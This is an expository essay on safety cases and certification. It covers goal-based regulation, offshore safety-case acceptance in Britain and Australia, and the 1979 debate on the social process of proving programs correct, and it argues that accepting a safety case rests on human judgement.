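# Certification as a social process: why accepting a safety case rests on human judgement

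## What a safety case is and who accepts it

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a particular system for a stated purpose, in a stated environment, without unacceptable risk. Companies write safety cases for oil platforms, railway signalling, nuclear plants, medical devices and military aircraft. In some of these industries, the law forbids operating without one. For example, an offshore operator in Britain or Australia may not run an installation until a regulator has accepted its safety case. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security.

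The practice spread after accidents. Lord Cullen led a public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea. According to *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the inquiry's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, draws a similar lesson from Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries had safety standards, and people had not simply ignored safety, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about it systematically and thoroughly.

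### Claims, arguments and evidence

According to Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, the purpose of a safety case is to argue that a system is "acceptably safe" to run in a given "context". The argument should be easy to follow, leave out nothing important and stand up to challenge. Nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the case has to show that the system meets some standard of tolerable risk. It refers to a particular context because almost anything, even a house brick (Kelly's example), is dangerous if used in the wrong way. The system can be a machine, a network of pipes or a set of operating procedures.

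A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is the concrete material offered in support, such as test results, design analyses or inspection records. An argument explains why the evidence, if it is good, establishes the claim. These definitions broadly follow *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. Large cases chain arguments, so that the conclusion of one becomes a premise of the next.

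The argument is the part of a safety case that authors most often leave out. Kelly reports, from his own reviews and conversations with other practitioners, that many safety cases contain hundreds of pages of failure analysis but almost nothing on how the analysis bears on the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess. He concludes that a company can own a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case.

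An invented example will serve from here on. A developer wants to run a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus. The shuttle finds pedestrians with a detector that learned its task from training data, so no engineer wrote down the rules by which it tells a person from a lamp post. The argument runs as follows:

- Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe on one route across the campus at up to 20 km/h.
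  - Sub-claim 1: the developer has found all the hazards.
  - Sub-claim 2: the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians.
    - Evidence: 30,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, with no miss.
  - Sub-claim 3: the brakes respond in time.
  - Sub-claim 4: the shuttle's control system enforces the speed limit.

The four sub-claims depend on one another. Brakes that stop the shuttle in time at 20 km/h may not do so at 35, so sub-claim 3 gives little assurance if sub-claim 4 is false. Sub-claim 1 differs from the rest because it concerns no component of the shuttle. If it is false, the detector, brakes and speed control could all work as claimed and the shuttle could still injure someone, for example by closing its door on a patient's arm. The example gives evidence only for the detector, and a real case would have to support the other three sub-claims too. Even for the detector,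 inferring a miss rate on the route from 30,000 clean encounters requires both statistics and some reason to think that the recorded encounters resemble future ones.

Two notations for drawing such arguments are in common use. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York originated in the early 1990s. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal", and a circle holds a reference to evidence, called a "solution". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which briefly describes how the lower goals support the higher one. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed, and would mark sub-claims 1, 3 and 4 here. Arrows join the symbols, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) forbids loops, so no goal can support itself.

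The other notation is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, which has only the three elements in its name. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a typical argument element reads "argue by considering safety of subsystems", and the writer can omit it where the intended audience will find the step obvious. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds that the two notations look much alike apart from the shapes and the direction of the arrows. He sees a larger difference in emphasis, with CAE users writing more about why each step holds and GSN users putting more into the overall structure.

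Neither notation makes an argument any truer. SCSC says that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must decide whether the top claim has enough support. It does claim that GSN helps developers, assessors and authorities understand the argument, debate it better and reach agreement sooner.

### Meeting set objectives or arguing for safety

Regulators have not always asked for a safety argument. Under a prescriptive regime, a regulator or standards body specifies what a developer must do, and the developer shows that it has done it. Safety cases belong to goal-based regimes, in which the authority sets the goal of acceptable safety and the developer has to argue that its system meets it.

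The usual contrast to a safety case is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, looked for the argument that might lie behind one group of these objectives, which concerns reviews of the software's high-level requirements. Two of them amount to checking that the software requirements correctly include everything in the requirements for the whole system and add nothing else. Rushby had to work out the purpose of the other five, one of which is that the requirements be verifiable. He suggests that some of them raise confidence in the checks behind the main two. DO-178C does not give the reasoning, so a developer can meet every objective without anyone having written down why meeting them makes the software fit to fly.

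That gap matters most to a developer who wants to use a new method. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the applicant supplies a rationale for them, but Rushby points out that this is hard to do when the guidelines contain no explicit rationale for their own methods.

Still, the record of the older approach is very good. Writing in 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software. Some incidents did stem from faulty requirements for systems built in software, but DO-178C does not cover requirements of that kind. In an earlier talk, *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (2006), Rushby was harder on the approach, summing up its attitude as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried." He also described a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two computers monitored the fuel system,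 and the healthier of the two was supposed to send its data to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults. The system selected one as the healthier and gave it control, although that computer could not send data at all. The backups stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed.

In that talk, Rushby says that set methods work well in fields that change slowly, where the rules can include lessons from past accidents, and less well where the problem or the technology is new. That seems about right, and a driverless shuttle with a learned detector is plainly in the second group. But goal-based regimes have a weakness too, because a developer who has to make its own argument can make a bad one. SCSC notes that standards that call for assurance often contain little guidance on how to tell whether a case is robust enough for its purpose.

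The two approaches also overlap. Kelly treats prescriptive requirements as a safety argument that somebody else has already outlined, in which meeting the requirements gives some degree of safety. The British defence standard for safety-critical software that he cites contains many individual requirements and also requires a reasoned software safety case.

### From submission to decision

A safety case mainly involves four parties. The developer builds the system. The operator runs it and, offshore, must often write and submit the case. An independent assessor examines a system or case that someone else produced, and a regulator decides whether operation may go ahead. Workers and the public bear much of the risk but usually have no vote in the decision. For the shuttle, the hospital would be the operator, and patients and visitors would be the public.

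A safety case is accepted when whoever must rely on it decides that it is good enough to act on. This can happen several times over the life of one system. SCSC lists acceptance of the safety concept, acceptance within the developer's own organisation, acceptance by a customer and approval by a regulator. Certification is narrower, because it requires a body with authority to decide formally that a system may be used. Rushby defines it as a judgement, based on documented evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given application in a given environment.

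In Australia's offshore industry, for example, the operator submits the safety case to the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). Under the regulations, NOPSEMA may ask for more information, then accepts or rejects the case and gives notice of its decision (Australian Government, 2024). NOPSEMA's *What is a safety case* gives the time limit as 90 days for a new case and 30 for a revised one, but within that time NOPSEMA may instead give notice that it cannot yet decide and propose a timetable.

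NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) describes how its staff assess a safety case. They first check formalities, such as whether the sender is the operator and which regulation the case is submitted under. A lead assessor then uses the submission and any further written information to judge whether the case is adequate. NOPSEMA generally assumes that what the operator has written is correct, but it always examines certain matters closely, including whether the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, whether its safety management reduces risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and whether the workforce took part in preparing the case. It cannot examine everything that closely, so for a new case it normally picks at least three topics to study in detail, including at least two on specific major accidents if possible.

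NOPSEMA will normally ask the operator for further information no more than twice, and each time it must allow at least 30 days for the answer. After that it prefers to reject the case. It also avoids accepting a case with conditions, since it takes the need for them as a sign that the case is weak. An operator facing rejection can amend and resubmit the case, normally within 180 days, and after a second rejection it can still make a new submission. Once a case is accepted, the operator has to revise it after five years, and NOPSEMA can withdraw its acceptance.

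Britain's procedure is looser than Australia's in at least one respect. Under HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2022), if an operator answers late or inadequately, the manager of the assessment considers whether to extend the decision date, with the agreement of the case manager and the operator. Under the Australian policy, much the same problem is a reason to refuse.

### Safe, sound and accepted

HSE accepts an offshore safety case when it judges that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance note to its inspectors on those regulations, describes acceptance as "a matter of professional judgement" and warns that it "does not mean that the installation is safe".

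Whether a system is safe, whether its safety case is sound, and whether that case has been accepted are three separate questions. Safety depends on the system and the place where people use it. The case is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Acceptance depends on a decision by somebody with the power to make it.

The shuttle example shows that a case's soundness, its acceptance and the system's safety can differ. Suppose the developer recorded the 30,000 encounters with an older version of the detector and has since replaced it. The case is now unsound, because it presents the results as evidence about software that nobody tested, yet the new detector may be excellent and the shuttle safe. Or suppose the hazard study overlooked the ambulances that reverse across the route. Sub-claim 1 is then false, but the case remains accepted. A regulator can also reject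 a sound case because the operator ran out of chances to explain it. The one firm link is that a sound case has a true top claim, so a system with a sound case is acceptably safe. This link is of limited use because, as Rushby stresses, real cases cannot amount to unequivocal proof, and nobody can confirm every premise about a system's future.

Only acceptance has direct legal force. Under the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a "current safety case" is one that the competent authority has accepted. HSE told its inspectors that, under the 2005 rules, an operator commits an offence by running an installation without an accepted case.

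The same note gives the tests for acceptability. On major accident hazards, the case must show no obvious breach of the law, or include a plan to correct it. It must contain all the factual information the regulations require. Its demonstrations must not be deficient, as they would be if, for example, flaws in the hazard study were likely to invalidate decisions based on it, or if further measures to reduce risk were reasonably practicable. An inspector applies these tests to the document and to any clarifications or amendments from the operator. "No verification is involved", according to the note, so HSE regards a deliberately misleading case as a serious contravention. The operator must "demonstrate" that it has the hazards under control, and HSE takes that word to mean "show" rather than "prove".

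## Proof as a social process in mathematics and software

A regulator who asks an operator to "show" rather than "prove" that hazards are under control asks for less than some computer scientists once hoped to get from software. A program is a precise text in a formal language, so it seemed possible to prove mathematically that it does what it should. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, published rules for such proofs in 1969. He looked forward to a time when people could prove the program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware correct. They could then predict the results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", as quoted in a column in Communications of the ACM, an American computing magazine.

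Program verification, or formal verification, means proving that a program meets a specification. For a sorting program, the specification might have an entry condition (the input is a list of 100 numbers) and an exit condition (the output is the same numbers in ascending order). The verifier has to prove that if the entry condition is true when the program starts, the program will finish and the exit condition will then be true.

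The American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought this hope rested on a mistake about mathematics. They first made the case in a 1977 conference paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, and made it again, at greater length and more harshly, in a 1979 magazine version with the same title.

### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a clerk could check the proof without understanding it. Mathematicians almost never write such proofs. Bertrand Russell showed in *Principia Mathematica* that ordinary proofs can in principle take this form, but after three long volumes he had got no further than elementary arithmetic. Mathematicians instead write arguments for other mathematicians that skip most of the detail. According to De Millo and colleagues, such an argument is only one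 step towards confidence in the theorem.

Published proofs are sometimes wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group produced another proof that supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues assume that mathematicians make mistakes, and argue that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct them.

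"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes how mathematicians come to accept a proof. A mathematician with a new proof tells colleagues about it, and drops it if nobody is convinced. If it survives, a draft circulates, referees read it, a journal prints it and reviewers look at it later. Readers put the proof into their own words, which often produces new proofs of the same theorem. Others generalise the result, use it in further proofs or connect it with another field, and each success makes the original more credible. Paul Cohen's technique of "forcing" in set theory went through this process. Hardly anyone understood it in 1964, but other logicians recast it in more familiar terms and found it useful, and by the late 1970s graduate students were routinely learning it.

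The social process of checking a proof depends on people wanting to read it. De Millo and colleagues quote an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year. With so many to choose from, readers pick the ones that look simple and interesting and ignore most of the rest.

### Why program proofs would not earn belief

De Millo and colleagues argue that no comparable social process could develop for program proofs. The proof of even a small program can run to dozens of pages, nearly all of it substitution and simple algebra. Nobody would sketch it on a napkin for a friend, restate it or build on it, so a programmer would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

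The specification raises a separate difficulty. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so at some point somebody has to translate one into the other without a proof. Real specifications are also long and odd. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. A proof that program and specification agree is worth something only if people derived the two independently. But in practice, when a program fails during design, engineers change either the program or the specification in light of the other.

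Real programs also keep changing after release. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect that a proof would still hold after a single line changed, or that the proof of a large system could be put together from proofs of its parts. If they were right, one program's proof is no use to anyone working on another program, and no community of readers can form.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also considered what would happen if a machine produced the proof. A programmer feeds in a 300-line program and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but not how reliable it is or what it will do outside its limits. The danger is that people then remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, wrote that they had made no special provision for run-time errors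 because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. In any case, De Millo and his colleagues thought that the message for a real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

In both the 1977 and 1979 versions of their paper, DeMillo and colleagues call software verification "bound to fail" and recommend the standards of engineers, who aim for reliability and do not expect perfection. In 1977, they still saw considerable evidence that social processes could also work for software verification, for instance if programmers reused general components that many people had examined. By 1979, they denied that any comparable process could take place among program verifiers.

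The argument is vivid but has little evidence behind it. *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, a University of Edinburgh teaching note, observes that De Millo et al. argue informally from experience and give one short example of an ugly condition from a program proof. It adds that many of the students accepted the argument uncritically. The weakest step is probably the assumption that nobody can reasonably rely on a proof until somebody has read it.

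### The letters of November 1979

Most readers who wrote in were delighted. Of the eleven letters in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, only two defended verification, one from Leslie Lamport of SRI International and one from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University.

Lamport did not believe that the correctness of a theorem "is to be decided by a general election". A theorem either follows from the axioms or it does not, and a program is a mathematical object that we can prove things about. He compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. But he accepted the human standard that De Millo and colleagues had praised and used it to argue against them. Mathematicians have to convince one another that their theorems are correct, he wrote, so programmers who publish programs should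 have to do the same.

Maurer answered point by point. He largely agreed about specifications. He distinguished program correctness (the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (the specification is what the users wanted), and said that only program correctness can be proved. He rejected the claim about change, because a careful change to a correct program leaves most of its proof intact. He also argued that a large proof can be made up of small ones. If a program consists of a main part and *n* subroutines, the verifier proves *n* + 1 pieces, and each proof relies only on the entry and exit conditions of the others.

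Maurer also disputed the claim that nobody gets excited about a program proof. A colleague of his could not prove that a certain sorting program always finishes. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and steps back one place after each swap, so its position *I* rises and falls. Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he saw the answer, and he drove back to tell his colleague. His answer used the quantity 2*U* − *I* + 99, where *U* is the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are out of order.

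- If the program makes no swap, *I* rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1.
- If it swaps and steps back, *U* and *I* each fall by 1 and the quantity again falls by 1.
- If it swaps at the very start of the list, it cannot step back, so *U* falls by 1, *I* rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 3.

The quantity is a whole number that falls on every pass and never goes below zero while the program is running, so the program must stop.

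The authors replied that Maurer's example helped their case. They said he could think about the program in his car because it was eleven lines long and interesting, and he would hardly do the same for a report writer buried in somebody's accounting software. They added that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ordinary testing.

They were right about the accounting software, but Maurer had another reply that does not depend on anyone being interested. Programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

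Other letter writers raised the problem of specifications. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, pointed out that a specification precise enough for a machine to read is itself a kind of program, with mistakes of its own. A verifier can show that the program and the specification agree, but not that either is what the customer meant. Richard Hill, a software manager in Switzerland, cited a survey of 69 organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17 per cent of the time spent on maintenance and enhancement. Improvements for users, better documentation and recoding for efficiency took 60 per cent. Hill concluded that programmers needed ways to avoid wrong specifications more urgently than they needed proofs.

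### Proofs about models and claims about machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof can establish what follows from the text of a program, given axioms about an abstract machine, but it cannot establish what a particular physical computer will do, because only observation and experiment can show whether the computer behaves like the abstract machine.

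In the talk *Theorem Proving for Verification*, Harrison (2008), an engineer at Intel, draws a chain of four items: the actual system, a design model, a formal specification and the actual requirements. Formal verification proves that the model satisfies the specification, but not that the model matches the system or that the specification captures the requirements.

Fetzer's point seems correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Hoare had already made an exception for the electronics, and a structural calculation for a bridge has the same limit. Verifiers can also extend proofs to lower levels of the system. In the 1980s, Computational Logic, Inc. produced machine-checked proofs about a processor, from its logic gates up to its machine code, and about compilers and an operating system to run on it. This work narrowed the gap between the model and the physical chip but did not close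 it.

VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence developed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses, became the subject of a legal dispute over how much of its design had been proved correct. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, has written about the dispute. The ministry's researchers described the chip at several levels, from a top-level specification down to the circuit, and aimed to show that each level correctly implemented the one above. Avra Cohn at Cambridge did part of this work with HOL, a theorem-proving program by Mike Gordon. In *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)*, Paulson (2018) describes Gordon as a pioneer of hardware verification. Cohn's machine-checked proofs did not extend to the circuit, and the designers relied on simulation and informal checks for the lower levels.

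Publicity for VIPER nevertheless presented it as a chip with a proof of correctness. Charter Technologies, which had a licence to exploit the design, sued the ministry over such claims in 1991 but went into liquidation before the case came to court, where a judge might have had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. Critics from the verification community took "proof" to mean an unbroken chain of formal steps from specification to circuit, which VIPER did not have. VIPER's defenders used the word more loosely, for an argument strong enough to convince competent people. A perfect proof checker would not have settled the dispute, which was over what the proof covered and what buyers could reasonably have understood by the word.

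### The forecast and the record

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, reassessed the argument after thirty years. They agree that proving and programming are social activities, but they see no conflict with formal verification. In their account, a proof certifies that a statement is true and explains why, and one text has traditionally done both. A proof assistant, a program that helps a person write a formal proof and checks every step, can take over the certifying and leave the explaining to people.

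They also found that the 1979 paper contained a better idea than its authors had realised. De Millo and colleagues had suggested that a specification is like a theorem and a program is like its proof. Logicians already had an exact version of this, the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which the "type" of a program plays the part of the theorem. An ordinary type says something simple, such as that a function returns a list. A richer type can hold an entire specification:

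∀*x* : *A*. {*y* : *B* | *R*(*x*, *y*)}

This is the type of a program that takes any input *x* of type *A* and returns an output *y* of type *B* such that *R*(*x*, *y*) holds. For sorting, *R*(*x*, *y*) would mean that *y* has the same numbers as *x*, in ascending order. Checking the proof then means checking the type, which a machine can do without running the program. A formal proof can use earlier theorems just as an ordinary one does, so it doesn't need to reduce everything to the axioms of set theory. This makes the 1979 estimates of impossibly long proofs much less convincing.

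A proof checker is a program too, and one of the 1979 letter writers had asked who would verify the verifier. The usual answer is to keep the part that needs trust small. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, describes the "LCF approach", in which users can write their own code to help build a proof without putting its correctness at risk. Their code can only build the proof by calling a small core program, which applies the rules of logic at each step. People need to examine the core carefully, but can then use it for any number of proofs.

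Mathematics has supplied one of the best counterexamples to the 1979 paper. Thomas Hales used extensive computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. According to Asperti and colleagues, reviewers for a leading journal worked on the proof for three years and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then turned to formal methods and eventually obtained a formal proof, so machine checking provided the certainty that the ordinary social process could not. Georges Gonthier also completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, the problem on which Kempe had gone wrong.

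For software, the best evidence concerns CompCert, a compiler for the C language. Xavier Leroy's team used a proof assistant to prove that its central stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. Other researchers later tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs and looks for cases where compilers disagree about the result. A reader quotes their findings in a comment on *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019), a blog post in which Lipton looks back at the 1979 paper he co-wrote. The testers had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tried. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where CompCert, as it stood in early 2011, produced wrong code. Lipton and his co-authors had found this sort of objective evidence missing in 1979.

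The Shape of Code, a sceptical blog, objects to calling the CompCert compiler verified when its developers have proved only some of its parts correct. The complaint is much like the one about VIPER.

The forecast that verification was bound to fail was wrong. Paulson returned to the 1979 paper on his blog in March 2025, in *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification*, and discussed Fetzer two weeks later. On the blog's front page, he describes verification as practical and says it has an essential role at Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia.

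Yet most software still has no proof. Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist whom Lipton quotes, wrote in 2019 that verification was widespread in hardware design but still rare for large software systems. The 1979 paper was right on this point. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, credited the reliability of ordinary software to careful review, well-chosen tests and the steady removal of errors from products in use, much as in other branches of engineering. One obstacle to proof has been the effort it takes. Asperti and colleagues cite an estimate by Hales that putting one page of textbook mathematics into machine-checkable form takes a week. Graciolli and Amin, in *You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification*, claim that AI is now removing the effort of writing proofs. If they are right, more programs will have proofs, but somebody will still have to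 decide what to prove.

Lipton himself now emphasizes that decision. He has mixed feelings about the paper, and asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" In 1979 he and his co-authors noted the gap between informal wishes and formal texts but said that, as opponents of formalism, they would not object to verification on that ground. Their point about the gap has turned out to be their most durable. Lipton also still holds that a good proof should explain and lead to new results. This is a sound view of mathematics, but it matters less for a compiler whose users only want it to work.

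The two sides never fully agreed. Donaldson (2010) reports that thirty years later the magazine's editor, Moshe Vardi, found the paper misguided, and that its surviving authors did not take this well. In 2021 De Millo and Lipton appeared at an online debate on the subject. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) notes that it was hardly a debate, since both speakers and the moderator agreed.

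### What carries over to safety cases

People need to review a safety case's specifications and assumptions even when it includes a perfect proof. Suppose the developer of the hospital shuttle proves that the control software never lets the measured speed exceed 20 km/h. If the software calculates speed from wheel rotation and a mechanic fits larger tyres, the shuttle will travel faster than the measured speed. A proof checker will still accept the proof, because it contains no errors. Someone who knows about vehicles has to notice the assumption about tyre size and ask who controls it. Someone also has to ask whether 20 km/h is slow enough outside the entrance to a children's ward.

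The 1979 argument's demand that people read every step of a proof does not carry over, because a checker can do that without tiring, even when the proof is long. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list's *Fetzer* thread takes roughly this view, agreeing with De Millo and colleagues that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but seeing little reason to worry about it. Reviewers can then spend their time on the statement of what the developer has proved and the assumptions behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, though they can still be long and hard to judge.

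The old complaint about dull documents also applies to safety cases. A good theorem attracts readers who want to use it, and their use tests it further, but hardly anyone reads the safety case for one oil platform or one shuttle route out of curiosity, and few people will ever generalise it. Most of its readers read it because it is their job, and they have a deadline and can study only a few topics in depth.

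## The argument that acceptance rests on human judgement

Several authors hold that nobody can settle a safety case by calculation, which makes it matter more that the people who read it are paid and have deadlines. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, takes it as given that we cannot prove software safe in the context of a whole system, so certifiers have to rely on confidence rather than proof. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, a sociological study of aviation regulators, writes that all facts are open to challenge, "and so our standard of proof has to be a social one".

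Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A safety claim is about a system in the world, while a proof is about a model of it.
2. Every safety case has steps that are not deductions, such as "we found all the hazards" or "this test shows that property".
3. How much risk is acceptable is a question of value.
4. No formal procedure settles these matters unless somebody judges what goes into it.
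5. The people who judge do so on behalf of others, under shared norms and with institutional authority.

The conclusion is that acceptance is a social act resting on judgement.

### The system and the model

Fetzer and Harrison made this distinction for programs and computers, and *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) makes it for assurance in general. A machine can do much of the checking of software against its specification, and of the specification against the requirements. It cannot check that the requirements express what the customer wants, or that the assumptions describe the world correctly. The mechanic who fits larger tyres to the hospital shuttle makes one of those assumptions false.

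One way to resist this premise is to narrow what certification covers. In 2010, the computer scientist Zhong Shao proposed that certifiers should treat software separately from its environment, including the hardware, the human operators and the physical world. Certification would then be a proof that the code meets a formal "dependability claim". Bender, Maibaum and colleagues reject this proposal in *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (2011). They argue that the dependability claim also needs evaluation, and that evaluating it requires looking at the larger system, where formal proof is not available.

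Their example is the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. In the early 1990s, its engineers verified all of the shutdown system's code, tens of thousands of lines, against formal requirements. They could do this because they had kept the shutdown system physically and logically separate from the control system, which had around half a million lines. But the verification was only one part of the safety case that went to the regulators. A certificate of the kind Shao wants would be worth having, but it would cover only a component, and the safety of people in Ontario depended on the whole power station.

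The shuttle's pedestrian detector is in a worse position, because there is hardly anything to prove about it. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, uses the term "actionable specification" for a statement of what a system should do that is precise enough to test or prove against. Engineers can write one for a collision-avoidance system, but nobody knows how to write one for recognising a hummingbird, or a pedestrian. Researchers do prove a property called local robustness. For a network *N*, an image *x*₀ and a small distance δ, it requires that

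∀*x*. ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀)

In words, every image that differs from *x*₀ by no more than δ gets the same label as *x*₀, whether or not that label is correct. If the detector labels a child in a wheelchair as a luggage trolley, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every image within δ of that one.

### Steps that are not deductions

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes Goodenough and colleagues, who write that an assurance case gives "defeasible reasons" for believing a claim, meaning good reasons that later information could still overturn. The claim that the shuttle's developer has found all the hazards rests on reasons of this kind. In his 2006 talk, Rushby borrowed the software engineer Anthony Hall's phrase "unbounded relevance" to describe the difficulty that there is no way to tell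 in advance where the list of things that might matter ends. Engineers can search systematically, for example by working backwards from an accident to its possible causes, but a team that searches well and finds twelve hazards still cannot deduce that there are only twelve.

Rushby's 2017 lectures contain a neat objection. An author can turn any such step into a deduction by adding whatever premise is missing. He writes the original step as

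*p*₁ AND *p*₂ AND … AND *p*ₙ SUGGESTS *c*

and the repaired step as

*a* AND *p*₁ AND *p*₂ AND … AND *p*ₙ IMPLIES *c*

For the shuttle, the *p*s would be the claims that the design deals adequately with hazard 1, hazard 2 and so on, and *a* would be the claim that these are the only hazards. The conclusion *c*, that the design deals adequately with all hazards, then follows strictly. Rushby wants authors to do this throughout. He argues that if they cannot say what *a* is, they do not know how large the gap in their argument is.

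So the premise as worded is false, or at least an author can make it false. The repair does not remove the doubt, and Rushby does not think it does. It moves the doubt into the evidence for *a*, where a reviewer has to consider how the team searched for hazards, how diligently, and how well the method has worked before. A more careful premise, which seems defensible, would be that every safety case relies on claims that its evidence supports but does not entail. The repaired argument is better because it gives the reviewer one plain sentence to challenge, but a hazard such as ambulances reversing across the shuttle's route exists whether or not anyone has listed it.

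### How much risk is acceptable

Numbers for acceptable risk can depend on goals and assumptions that people choose, even when they look like findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, associates a well-known probability, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, with failures that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely. In his 2006 talk, Rushby derived this figure from the goal of losing no aircraft of a given type during the life of the whole fleet, assuming that the fleet will fly 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems and each subsystem can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. Dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour among them gives 10⁻⁹ each.

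He also derived the figure from accident rates. Large jets had about 2 fatal accidents per million hours in 1960 and 0.5 by 1980, and forecasters expected 0.3 by 1990. If the target for a new aircraft is 0.1 per million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same division again gives 10⁻⁹.

Even if we accept the arithmetic, "lose no aircraft" and "do better than the trend" are goals that people chose. The FAA itself presents the number only as one of several "aids to engineering judgment".

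A regulator who tried to set the limit at the level of risk people already tolerate would still have to make a choice, because people tolerate very different risks in different settings. Rushby lists typical annual deaths in the United States in the years before 2017: more than 400,000 from medical errors, 35,000 on the roads, 12,000 from firearms, between 3 and 70 from terrorism, and none from airliner crashes or nuclear accidents. He says public tolerance of a risk is unrelated to the statistical threat. People mind more when an event would kill many at once, when they have not agreed to the exposure and when they have no control over what happens. A survey would therefore produce many limits, and somebody would have to decide whether a hospital shuttle is more like surgery, road traffic or flying. Nor could a survey settle whether it is right to impose the risk on a patient on crutches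 who has to cross the route and never agreed to it.

British law mostly sets a test for acceptable risk rather than a numerical limit. Operators must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the court explained that deciding what is "reasonably practicable" means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The operator may stop reducing the risk only when the sacrifice of going further is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This favours safety, because a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

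Suppose a second sensor for the shuttle would cost £200,000 and prevent 0.01 deaths, on average, over the vehicle's life. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor's benefit is worth £20,000, and its cost is ten times that. If the hospital uses £10 million, the cost is only twice the benefit. (All these figures are invented.) The test doesn't set the value of preventing a death or the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross. Both are questions of value, whereas the estimate of 0.01 deaths is a question of fact, although a hard one. Questions of value can still have wrong answers. A hospital that valued a patient's life at £500 would be wrong, even if its arithmetic were correct.

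### Can judgement itself be formalised?

A critic could accept all this and still deny that people must do the judging. Experienced reviewers presumably respond to features of the safety case, so somebody could write those responses down as rules for a machine to apply.

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, took a step in this direction with a small example, which came from Michael Holloway of NASA and concerned a control system with three hazards. Rushby translated the argument into logic. Its main rule, in simplified form, is:

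`appropriate(claim) AND (FORALL h IN hazards: handled(h)) IMPLIES safe(system)`

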